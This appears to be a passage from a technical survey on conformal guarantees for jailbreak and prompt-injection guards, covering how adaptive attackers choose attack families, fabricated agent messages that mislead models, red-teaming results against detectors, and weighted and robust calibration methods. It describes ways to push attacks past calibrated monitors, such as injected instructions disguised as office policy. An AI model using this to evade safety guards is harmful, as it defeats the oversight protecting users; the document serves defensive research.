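An attacker can raise the success rate without inventing new attacks. Suppose the calibration attacks come in equal numbers from two families, A and B, and the threshold lets through 1% of A and 9% of B. An attacker who picks a family at random succeeds 5% of the time, so a 5% bound holds. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts tries each family several times and keeps the one with more successes, choosing at random if they are tied.

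| Tries per family | Chance of choosing B | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 98% | 8.8% |

With enough tries, the rate approaches 9%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 further independent attempts succeeds is 85%, up from 64%.

If the two families never produce the same prompt, the total variation distance between an even mix and B alone is 0.5, so the general limit is 55%. The threshold-crossing identity gives the true net loss, which is 4 points. Half of the attempts switch from A to B. If we pair the old and new attacks at random, 4.46% of attempts (0.5 × 0.99 × 0.09) go from stopped to successful, and 0.46% (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.91) go from successful to stopped.

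With more families, the gap can be much larger. The α/p limit for a group that makes up a share p of the total also applies to families. Conf-Guard's data contain 13 strategies. If all 13 were equally common, one of them could succeed 65% of the time under a valid 5% bound.

A developer can close this gap by computing a threshold for each family and using the strictest one for all traffic. If every family has the same number of independent calibration attacks, even the worst family then succeeds at most 5% of the time on average over calibration sets. For any rate t, each family has a threshold that lets through exactly a share t of its attacks. Some family can exceed t only if the deployed threshold is looser than the strictest of these thresholds. The family with that strictest threshold must then have received too loose a threshold from its own calibration attacks, which is no more likely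 than if it were the only family. An attacker therefore gains nothing, on average, by searching among the recorded families. However, the guard stops more harmless conversations, and the developer needs at least 19 attacks from every family.

This does not help with families missing from the calibration set, such as the three strategies held out in Conf-Guard's test. Treating an attacker's whole series of attempts as one calibration example would not cover learning either, because the final threshold determines which attempts fail, and the test attackers would never have faced it. A second red team for Conf-Guard would have the same problem.

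### Wrong answers from other agents

Hu and Su measured how far a conformal guarantee can fall when an attacker changes the scores after calibration. They studied coverage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions and did not test a bound on jailbreaks. Their study is still relevant here because the attacker acts on a threshold the developer has already fixed.

The model first answers each question alone. Each answer's score is one minus the probability that the model gives it. The attacker then shows the model the same question with six fabricated messages attributed to other agents. Each message is one line, such as a name followed by "I think this answer is (B)". In the main condition, all six messages give the same wrong answer.

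Hu and Su tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two question sets, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. They calibrated on the answers the models gave alone and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. They repeated the experiment three times with new fabricated messages.

With a 90% target, coverage was 90.0% when the models answered alone and 73.9% when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer. These wrong answers lowered coverage to 86.4% with a 95% target, but did not lower it with a 99% target, because the prediction sets contained nearly every answer. When the agents disagreed or all gave the correct answer, coverage under the 90% target rose to about 94%, so the presence of other agents was not enough to cause the failure. In one of the three runs, the wrong answers pushed 19.8% of the model–question pairs out of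 coverage and brought 3.2% in, a net loss of 16.6% that matches the measured loss in that run.

When each model had its own threshold, coverage under pressure ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for Gemma-2-9B, with Llama-3.1-8B at 72% and Mistral-7B at 74%. Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when they answered alone, but the wrong messages lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. The larger Qwen2.5-32B was about as vulnerable as the 7B model, with coverage falling to 63%. Across six smaller models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8%.

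### A small drop in the average

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities to form a single predictor. Its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7% when the attacker targeted every question, and the loss was uneven. They ranked the questions by the probability that the predictor, answering alone, gave to the correct answer. Coverage of the lowest tenth was already poor without an attack. In the next tenth, just on the covered side of the threshold, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. Those figures are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across splits, because each split puts only about 15 questions in that tenth. In the top 30%, coverage under attack was still 97.3%.

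An attacker would need the answer key to pick out exactly that group. Hu and Su therefore tested three attackers without the answer key, each of whom attacked 10% of the questions. The first queried the system beforehand and attacked the questions on which it was least confident. Coverage of those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. The second saw only the prediction sets and attacked the questions with the largest ones, which lowered coverage by 37.9 points. The third never queried the system and used a separate model to guess which questions were hard, which lowered coverage by 36.4 points. Attacking a random 10% lowered coverage by only 14.3 points.

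The first of these attackers lowered the monitored average only from 90.1% to 86.0%, even though the system missed the correct answer on about half of the targeted questions. Because 90% of the questions are untouched, the total variation bound limits the fall in the average to 10 points, but it sets no such limit on the loss among the targeted questions.

These attackers adapted by choosing their targets. Their messages came from fixed templates, and nobody revised them after seeing how the model responded, so an attacker who did might do more damage.

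The fall in coverage matters more when a system acts on its prediction sets. Hu and Su tested a policy from earlier work on debates between models, in which the system acts alone if the set contains exactly one answer and otherwise asks a human. When the wrong messages changed the predictor's top answer from correct to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of cases overall and in 71.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B.

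### What restored coverage, and what it cost

Hu and Su restored average coverage to 90.0% by calibrating on answers that the models gave under the same pressure. Coverage of the targeted tenth rose from 47.4% to 83.9%. The system now acted on the wrong answer in 2.6% of the cases where its top answer had changed from correct to wrong.

The repair makes the prediction sets larger but does not make the models harder to mislead. It lowered the minimum probability for keeping an answer from 0.103 to 0.009, which increased the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. As a result, the system acted without a human on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% with no attack and the original threshold. Most of that fall came from the attack, which alone had reduced the figure to 9.2%.

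The developer also needs to know what kind of pressure to calibrate for. Hu and Su argue that a defender who could tell which questions were under attack could drop them. A developer who cannot tell could apply the looser threshold to every question, but that threshold would still be matched to these six messages and might fail against more persuasive ones.

The other repairs helped less. Likelihood-ratio weights, which adjust for a change in the inputs, had no effect because the questions were the same. Separate thresholds for each model left three of the four models below target. Lowering α from 10% to 5% reduced action on the wrong answer from 12.1% to 1.9%, but coverage of the targeted group was still 21 percentage points below its new 95% target. The lower α also reduced the share of attacked questions on which the system acted alone from 9.2% to 2.6%.

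Another way of building the prediction sets appeared to resist the attack only because its sets contained an average of 4.0 of the four possible answers. Hu and Su recommend that developers choosing between models test how often each one changes its answer under pressure. In their main data, this rate ranked six models by coverage under attack fairly well, while confidence and accuracy without pressure did not. Six models are too few to set a safe cut-off for the rate.

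### How much attackers gain from feedback

Three studies from 2026 compare attackers who get feedback with attackers who don't, given the same number of attempts. None involves a conformal bound, but they give some idea of how far attacks can move away from a calibration set.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests agents that read emails, tickets and other business records in which an attacker has planted instructions. In one comparison, an attacking model wrote instructions for 96 scenarios, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the target and the judge. A single attempt succeeded in 55.2% of scenarios. Repeating the same text up to three times succeeded in 68.8%, and using the judge's comments to rewrite it after each failure succeeded in 77.1%.

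Repetition added 13.6 points and feedback another 8.3. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from feedback runs from −4 to +21 points, so feedback may have made no difference. If every scenario had been equally easy, at least one of three independent attempts would have succeeded in about 91% of them. The actual success rate with repetition was much lower, as Feng and colleagues' model would predict when scenarios differ in difficulty. The absolute rates are also higher than a random sample would give, because Dingeto and Leeney selected scenarios in which attacks on the same model had already succeeded at least partly.

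*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) resembles the two-family example but uses a fixed library of 30 attacks. The attacker may try five attacks on each harmful request and has to choose which to try first. The attacker can rank them by past success, have a language model adjust that ranking to suit the request, or add feedback from earlier requests to the language model's ranking.

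Against GPT-5.2 without a guard, feedback raised the success rate of the language model's ranking within five tries only from 79.0% to 79.8% of requests. With LlamaGuard in front of the model, ranking by past success rates succeeded on 19.0% of requests, the language model's ranking on 28.0%, and that ranking with feedback on 34.6%. On the first try, feedback raised the success rate from 5% to 14%.

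The difference seems to come from how much the guard changed which attacks worked. The attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Feedback helps an attacker most when a change like this has made old results unreliable, and the same change may also make a developer's calibration scores unreliable.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for an attacker given many more attempts. The system combines harmful requests with jailbreak tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet, which allows more than eight trillion combinations. A small neural network chooses which combinations to try and is updated after each verdict. Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time and the network's choices succeeded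 45.0% of the time. Against Mistral-7B, the rates were 25.2% for random combinations and 56.7% for the network's choices.

The network chose the request as well as the tactic, so part of the gain may come from finding easier requests. A more exploratory version reached only 15.5% against Llama-3-70B. Even so, the random attacker and the one that learned drew on the same material. A developer who calibrated on random combinations would have a bound that is valid for random attackers but could be wrong by a factor of five for an attacker who learned.

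### Attackers who optimise against the defence

An attacker can also search for new wording instead of choosing from a list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In each round of an automated attack, the attacker proposes candidates, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one of these, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the search.

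The four detectors in the study are the most relevant to conformal guards, because they also score each input and compare the score with a threshold. Nasr and colleagues gave the search the detector's confidence and its decision on whether to flag each attempt. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many successful instructions looked like ordinary office policy, such as a request to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not flag such text without many more false alarms.

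An attacker can sometimes break a defence without knowing how it works. MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. When a search had no information about this method, 76% of its attacks succeeded, and with full knowledge of the method the rate was 95%. The search used many queries, so these rates are comparable to the success rate over a long series of attempts, not to α, which applies to a single attempt.

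Nasr and colleagues do not describe any of the 12 defences as conformal, and the evaluations of Conf-Guard and of Rahman and colleagues' controller did not include an optimising attacker. Calibration alone seems unlikely to stop the kind of search that Nasr and colleagues ran, because it sets a detector's threshold but leaves its scores unchanged, and the search finds harmful text that scores as harmless. A stricter threshold should make such text harder to find, but neither evaluation can show how much harder, or how far above α the success rate would rise.

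## Reweighting old attacks to match new ones

A developer who knows how attacks have changed can keep using the old calibration attacks by reweighting them. If one technique has become more common, the developer gives calibration attacks that use it more weight when setting the threshold. This method, called weighted conformal prediction, restores the guarantee if the weights are correct. However, the correct weights depend on what attackers will do next, which the developer usually has to guess.

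### Setting a weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) for cases where inputs arrive with new frequencies but the relation between an input and its outcome stays the same. For a guard, this means that attackers may change how often they use each attack, but a given attack must still lead to the same replies and scores with the same probabilities. The method cannot help against an attacker who changes the scores without changing the inputs, as in Hu and Su's experiment, because every weight then equals one.

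The weight of an attack x is the likelihood ratio w(x), its probability among the new attacks divided by its probability among the old ones. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the calibration attacks and x the new one. Each calibration attack gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new attack gets the remaining share, which is w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold is the smallest value at which the calibration attacks scoring at or below it have a combined share of at least 1−α. If all of them together have less than that, the threshold is infinite and the guard stops everything. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

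The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we know the n+1 attacks but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one, whereas under covariate shift, attack i is the new one with probability pᵢ. The new attack therefore scores above the weighted threshold with probability at most α.

For example, suppose 180 of 200 calibration attacks come from family A and 20 from family B, but the two families are now equally common. Each A attack gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each B attack gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. With α = 5%, the ordinary rule leaves nine calibration attacks above the threshold. If two of them are from A and seven from B, the guard misses 1.1% of A and 35% of B, or 18% of the new mix. The weighted rule never leaves more than one B attack above the threshold.

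The new attack's own weight also counts toward the total, so an attack from B makes up 5/205, or 2.4%, of it. To meet a 2% target, a developer would have to stop every such attack, whereas with the ordinary rule they could certify rates as low as 1/201, or 0.5%. If the guard cannot identify a conversation's family, it can use the weight of 5 for every conversation, which can only make the threshold stricter.

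Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb gives its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, the effective sample size is 200²/555.6 = 72. For a 5% target, the standard deviation of the true attack success rate across calibration sets rises from 1.5 percentage points with 200 attacks to 2.5 with 72. This formula ignores the scores, so it can be too optimistic. If the guard misses only attacks from B, the estimate depends on just the 20 attacks from B.

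Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weighted method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to make some conditions more common. The target coverage was 90%. Across 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 82.2% with the ordinary threshold and 90.8% with the true weights. Coverage varied more from split to split with the weights. The ordinary method varied just as much on unshifted data when its calibration set was cut to the weighted method's effective sample size.

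### A family with no calibration attacks

Now suppose attackers add a family C that had no chance of appearing among the old attacks. Computing its weight would require dividing by zero, and the theorem excludes this case. If the guard could recognise an attack from C, it could treat the weight as infinite and stop the conversation, but in practice that would mean blocking anything unfamiliar. If the guard cannot recognise C, it applies a threshold that the developer computed from A and B alone.

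A family that was rare among the old attacks causes similar trouble. If C made up one in 1,000 of the old attacks, about 82% of calibration sets of 200 would contain none. If C then grows to 20% of attacks, its weight is 200, and a calibration set with a single C attack would have an effective sample size of about 3. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) constructs cases where the weights can be arbitrarily large and an unlucky calibration set leaves coverage below the target. A marginal guarantee permits this even when the weights are exactly right.

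### Discounting older attacks

Barber, Candès and colleagues avoid likelihood ratios in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. The developer chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration attack in advance, according to how much it should resemble the next one. The new attack always has weight 1. The threshold is again a weighted quantile, and

loss of coverage ≤ Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

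Here Z is the sequence of calibration attacks followed by the new attack, Zⁱ is the same sequence with attack i and the new attack swapped, and TV is the total variation distance. If the attacks are independent, TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the TV distance between the distributions of attack i and the new attack. The bound is small if the attacks with the most weight come from nearly the same distribution as the new one.

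The theorem holds for any joint distribution of attacks, but the developer needs some reason to think the sum is small. If the attacks are exchangeable, every distance is zero and any fixed weights preserve the full guarantee. But if the weights are estimated likelihood ratios, a bad estimate can reduce coverage even when the attacks have not changed.

The weights work best when attacks drift slowly. Suppose the developer multiplies the weight by ρ for each step back in time, and the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation distance from one attack to the next. Then the loss is at most 2ε/(1−ρ). If the attacks instead changed abruptly, and the developer has since added k attacks of the new kind to the record, the loss is at most ρᵏ. The table gives both bounds for a long record, with a drift of one percentage point per 100 attacks (ε = 0.0001).

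| ρ | Largest loss under slow drift | Largest loss with 100 attacks since an abrupt change | Lowest α the developer can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 20 points | 90 points | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 2 points | 37 points | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.2 points | under 0.01 points | 10% |

The last column follows from the new attack's share of the total weight, which is about 1−ρ. Faster discounting limits the loss but leaves too few effective examples to certify a low rate. With ρ = 0.90, the guard must stop everything to meet a 5% target.

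No choice of ρ helps with the first attack of a new kind, because k is then zero and the bound on the loss is 100 points. With ρ = 0.99, the developer needs about 300 attacks of the new kind to bring the bound below 5 points, and by then the attacker may have changed method again. Barber and colleagues say that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for an example unlike anything in the data.

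In a test on simulated data with ρ = 0.99 and a 90% coverage target, the weights raised average coverage from 83.5% to 88.4% when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly twice in 2,000 steps, and from 83.8% to 88.8% when it drifted gradually. The prediction intervals were about 15% wider in both cases. No attacker timed these changes to do damage. An average over the whole run can also hide a short period of poor coverage after each change.

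The developer also has to choose the weights without looking at the attacks. If the developer notices a new technique and then gives the older attacks less weight, the weights depend on the data. The bound must then use distances conditional on those weights, and these distances may be larger.

### When new data depend on old data

Weighted conformal prediction also assumes that the new attack is independent of the calibration attacks. An attacker who has probed the deployed guard violates this assumption, because the calibration attacks determined the threshold, which influences what the attacker sends. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study this kind of dependence in protein engineering and call it feedback covariate shift. An engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses it to choose the next protein. The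 earlier measurements affect which protein is chosen but not the properties of any given protein.

Fannjiang and colleagues compute the weight of protein i by supposing that it had been the new protein and the actual new protein had been in the training data. The engineer would then have trained a slightly different model and chosen proteins with different probabilities. The weight is protein i's likelihood ratio under those probabilities. To calculate it, the engineer must know how every possible data set would change the next choice, which is feasible because the engineer designed the selection procedure.

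Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the argument to any joint distribution with a density f. Given the n+1 examples in unknown order, the probability that example i is the new one is

(sum of f over all orderings with example i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Using these probabilities as weights gives coverage of at least 1−α. Exchangeability is the special case where f is the same for every ordering, so each weight is 1/(n+1).

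Despite its title, the paper does not give a developer a usable bound against every attacker. Prinster and colleagues point out that the general formula requires knowing f and summing over (n+1)! orderings. With 19 calibration attacks, the fewest that can support a 5% target, the sum covers about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

Both problems become manageable when an automated agent chooses the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. The factors for the outcomes then cancel, leaving only the probabilities with which the agent chose each input. The agent's operators know these probabilities and can approximate the sum using only the last few steps. In simulated protein design with a neural network, versions that used the last three or four steps maintained the target coverage for ten rounds, while ordinary and one-step methods lost it. But some of the prediction intervals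 were infinitely wide.

For attacks, the corresponding factors are the probabilities that the attacker sends each attack after seeing which earlier ones failed. The developer does not know these probabilities. Two attackers with different strategies can send the same attacks in the same order and still require different weights.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's knowledge of its own behaviour to limit the shift. The method starts with a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action) that is known to be safe. Calibration data from this policy set a cap on how much more likely a new policy may make any action. The agent can enforce the cap because it can compute an action's probability under both policies and reject actions that exceed it, but a developer cannot impose one on an attacker. The method also requires the environment to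 respond to a given action as it did before.

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (November 2026), Guo, Prinster and colleagues proposed a faster way to approximate the weights for an agent that keeps updating its policy. They make a square table of the probability that each policy gives to each recorded action, then rescale the rows and columns until each sums to one. The last row gives the approximate weights. They also add a safety margin for errors in the estimated risk of every candidate policy. They aim to keep the true risk below its limit with a chosen probability at each round, but the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

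The guarantee also assumes that the situations the agent faces are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. For a chatbot, those situations are the users' prompts, which an attacker controls. Guo and colleagues did test a language model on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, using refusal to reduce errors. But they used a predetermined sequence of model versions, and they note that the data did not feed back into the policy in this experiment.

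### Estimating the weights from observed attacks

A developer may not need to understand an attacker's strategy to estimate the weights, because a sample of recent attacks shows how the mix has changed. The usual approach is to train a classifier to distinguish recent attacks from old ones. If the classifier gives an attack a probability p̂ of being recent, the estimated weight is p̂/(1−p̂), up to a constant that cancels. This can take much less work than building a new calibration set, because nobody has to judge whether each recent attack succeeded.

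In the wing-noise experiment, weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage, as good as the true weights. The test was favourable because it had only five input variables and one of the two classifiers assumed the correct mathematical form for the shift. The other classifier, a random forest, gave a probability of 1 that an example was new in about 2% of cases. This would have made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Text can vary in far more ways, so a classifier could probably separate new jailbreaks from old ones with near certainty much more often.

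The sample of recent attacks may also be biased, because developers learn mostly about attacks that their guard stopped. In the two-family example, the ordinary threshold stopped 98.9% of A and 65% of B. If the developer sees only stopped attacks, an even mix looks like 60% A and 40% B. The estimate understates the share of B, the more dangerous family, and would completely miss a family that always gets through.

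When the weights are estimated, the guarantee holds for the mix of attacks that the weights describe. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) applies an argument from Lei and Candès (2021) to show that the attack success rate exceeds α by at most the total variation distance between that mix and the actual one.

If the developer assumes 60% A and 40% B when the truth is 50% each, the distance is 0.1 and the limit is 15%. Comparing each family's true and assumed shares gives a better limit. Neither family is more than 1.25 times as common as the developer assumes, so the success rate is at most 1.25 × 5% = 6.25%. Moderate errors about known families therefore do limited damage, but this calculation gives no limit if the developer assigns zero probability to a family that attackers use.

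*Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) shows that the loss of coverage vanishes with enough data if the average error in the estimated ratio goes to zero. However, *Weight Clipping* describes cases with very large ratios where learned weights fail badly at realistic sample sizes.

Some errors in the weights do not matter because they do not affect the scores. In one simulation in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the total variation distance between the estimated and true input distributions was 0.19, but the discrepancy measured on the scores was only 0.003. The estimate was still useless for a guarantee about one particular calibration set, because one weight was as large as 36 and allowing for such weights required a correction of 20 percentage points, twice the permitted error rate of 10%.

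A developer can partly check the estimated weights by testing how well a classifier can still tell the old attacks from the recent ones after reweighting. If the classifier does little better than chance, the weights are probably good. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a lower limit on coverage from the classifier's performance. The check only covers attacks like those in the recent sample.

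Even a perfect estimate describes only past attacks. Suppose an attacker has failed three times with family A. One kind of attacker would try A again, while another would switch to B after a third failure. Both produce the same record, so the developer cannot determine from it which weights to use for the fourth attempt. Data on many earlier attackers might help, but only if the next attacker resembles them, which is another exchangeability assumption. The attacker may also respond to the reweighted threshold by changing the mix of attacks again.

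If the families are known, the developer does not need to estimate the mix. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, construct prediction sets that meet the coverage target under every shift in a class chosen in advance. If that class includes all mixtures of A and B, a 5% bound holds for any mixture attackers choose, even if they choose it after studying the guard's past decisions. This requires that the attacks within each family keep the same distribution and do not depend on the calibration set. Applying the strictest of the per-family thresholds to all traffic is a cruder way to get similar protection.

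The approach of Gibbs and colleagues lets the threshold vary between families, which should spare more harmless conversations. To use it, the guard has to assign each conversation to a family, and an attacker can try to disguise a B attack as an A attack. This changes the attacks within family A, which a class of mixtures does not allow for. The class also cannot include a new family C, because every shift in it only reweights attacks that were possible when the developer collected the calibration set.

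## Guarantees against any change of limited size

Robust conformal prediction assumes that an attacker can change each input only slightly. Unlike reweighting, it does not require any idea of what attackers will send next. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice.

The attacker starts from an unaltered input x and may replace it with any x̃ within a distance ε. The prediction set should satisfy

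P(the set for x̃ contains the true answer, for every x̃ within ε of x) ≥ 1−α.

For images, the distance is usually the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values per image. With ε = 0.125, an attacker can change every value by a little over half a step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, or a single value by about 32 steps.

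### Why learning does not help within the limit

The developer sets the threshold using the worst scores an attacker could cause. Let S⁺ be the highest score that the true answer can receive for any x̃ within ε of an input. The developer computes S⁺ for every calibration example and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold. If the unaltered inputs are exchangeable, so are their worst-case scores, and by the usual rank argument the new input's S⁺ is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α. No change within the limit can push the score above S⁺, so the altered input's score is also at or below the threshold with at least that probability.

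The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the result of every earlier attempt. Repeated attempts on the same input don't help her either, because if the input's S⁺ is below the threshold, every altered version fails. With α = 5%, the chance that any of 20 attempts on one input succeeds is at most 5%, compared with up to 64% for 20 independent attempts under an ordinary bound of 5% per attempt. The chance of at least one success can still grow with the number of different inputs she attacks.

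The unaltered inputs must still be exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the attacker may choose how to change an input but not which inputs to change. Suppose 5% of photographs have an S⁺ above the threshold. An attacker who can find those photographs and sends only those always succeeds. Hu and Su's attackers did something similar when they picked the questions on which a model had the lowest confidence.

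Nobody can compute S⁺ exactly for a large neural network, so practical methods use an upper bound on it or adjust the threshold to the same effect. Loose bounds lead to large prediction sets.

### Averaging the score over noise

Gendler and colleagues introduced the first such method, randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), in 2021. It works with any score between 0 and 1.

1. Make many copies of the input, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and average the score over the copies.
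2. Convert the average with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Compute the threshold from the converted calibration scores in the usual way.
4. Raise the threshold by ε/σ.

The noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so their average scores cannot differ much. On the converted scale, they differ by at most ε/σ for any network.

If ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.5, then ε/σ is 0.25. A smoothed score of 0.90 converts to 1.28. Adding 0.25 gives 1.53, which converts back to about 0.937. An attacker can therefore raise a smoothed score from 0.90 to at most 0.937, and raising a threshold of 0.90 to 0.937 compensates for this. With σ = 0.25, the threshold would have to rise to 0.963. More noise means a smaller adjustment, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

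### The missing sampling error

The ε/σ limit applies to the exact average over all possible noise, but a real system averages over a few hundred noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that RSCP ignored this difference, so its guarantee did not hold for the system people would run. Bounding the error of each calibration score separately would not solve the problem, because the threshold depends on all the scores, so all the bounds must hold at once. With 10,000 calibration examples and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance of that is about 0.0045%.

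Their repair, RSCP+, uses the average over N noisy copies as the score itself. This average varies at random, but in the same way for calibration examples and new ones, so exchangeability holds. Sampling error then matters only for the new example, where the proof has to connect the average before the attack with the average after it. RSCP+ keeps a label if

Ŝ − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ), with b = √(−ln β / 2N).

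Here Ŝ is the label's average score, and β is the chance that a single error bound fails. The developer computes τ for an error rate of α − 2β because either of two such bounds may fail.

This guarantee can require very large prediction sets. Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and β = 0.001, which makes b about 0.116. With their CIFAR-10 settings of ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, any τ above about 0.64 makes the right-hand side so large that even the worst possible score of 1 passes. With the standard scores and a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets were valid but useless because they contained all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

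Yan and colleagues recovered useful sets by transforming the score before smoothing it. Raising a threshold enlarges the sets only slightly if few examples have scores just above it. The transformation replaces each score with its rank among 500 extra examples, then applies a steep S-shaped function that spreads out the scores near the threshold. It reduced the average set to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100. Combined with a tighter error bound, it reduced the average on ImageNet to 59. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 cut the CIFAR-10 average to 1.8 but took 16 times the computation.

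The transformation does not always help. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested it on a different CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.03. Even with 1,024 copies, the prediction sets contained an average of 8.4 of the 10 labels. The result depended heavily on which extra examples they drew, and in many cases the sets still contained every label. Yan and colleagues' network was trained on noisy images and this one was not, which may explain part of the difference.

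### Bounding the network directly

Jeary and colleagues use a verifier instead of noise. A verifier is a program that passes a whole range of inputs through a network layer by layer and computes limits on the output. The developer can use it during calibration to find an upper bound on each S⁺. Alternatively, the developer can calibrate as usual and use the verifier to find a lower bound on each label's score over the range of inputs near the one that arrives. The unaltered input lies in that range, so if its prediction set would have contained the true label, the set built from these lower bounds does too.

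On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03 and a 90% target, the sets averaged 4.5 labels when the verifier ran on each new image and 5.0 when it ran during calibration. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 1.7 labels, and RSCP+ averaged 10, the total number of labels. The method also works for numerical predictions and for other ways of limiting the change, such as a limit on the change to each pixel.

Verification is hard to scale to large networks, because exact verification takes too long and the faster approximations give bounds too loose to use. It took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothed scores. A developer who verifies during calibration does so only once, but has to recalibrate to use a different ε.

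### From thousands of noisy copies to one

Later smoothing methods need far fewer copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, count copies instead of averaging their scores. Their method, BinCP, calibrates a score level τ and keeps a label if at least 60% of its noisy copies score at or below τ. To allow for an attack, it lowers the required share from 60% to

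Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − ε/σ),

which is about 50% for ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.5. One such calculation covers every image, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test image. Since each copy now gives a yes-or-no result, the developer can also use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which is tighter.

On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies of each input were enough to produce small prediction sets, while the best earlier smoothing method needed about 2,000. At ε = 0.02, the sets were half the size of those from Jeary and colleagues' verifier, although the choice of networks may explain part of the difference. Running a network 150 times for every input still takes a lot of computation.

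*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the number of noisy copies per input to one. Its method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration example and once to the new input, then calibrates in the ordinary way at a higher coverage level. RCP1 adjusts the coverage probability rather than the scores. If the system covers noisy copies of unaltered inputs with probability c, it covers noisy copies of altered ones with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ). To guarantee 90% coverage with ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.5, the developer calibrates at 93.7%, by the same calculation as in the RSCP example.

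A stricter level requires more calibration examples. The table gives the fewest that can certify a 5% error rate with σ = 0.5.

| ε | Coverage level to calibrate at | Fewest calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.125 | 97.1% | 34 |
| 0.25 | 98.4% | 62 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 244 |
| 1 | 99.99% | about 7,500 |

In tests, RCP1's sets were about as large as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that RCP1 takes 2 minutes 46 seconds to process 5,000 ImageNet images with a large image model, compared with almost six hours for BinCP with 128 copies. The same idea extends to conformal risk control. In street scenes, they limited the share of pedestrian pixels that a system missed to 15%. Protection against small changes increased the area marked as possibly containing pedestrians from 18.9% to 25.2% of the image.

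RCP1's guarantee is weaker than those of the earlier methods because it holds only on average over the noise. If the system reuses the same noise, an attacker who knows that noise can break coverage. Fresh noise prevents this, but an attacker who resubmits an image then gets a new draw each time, so repeated attempts matter again, even on a single input.

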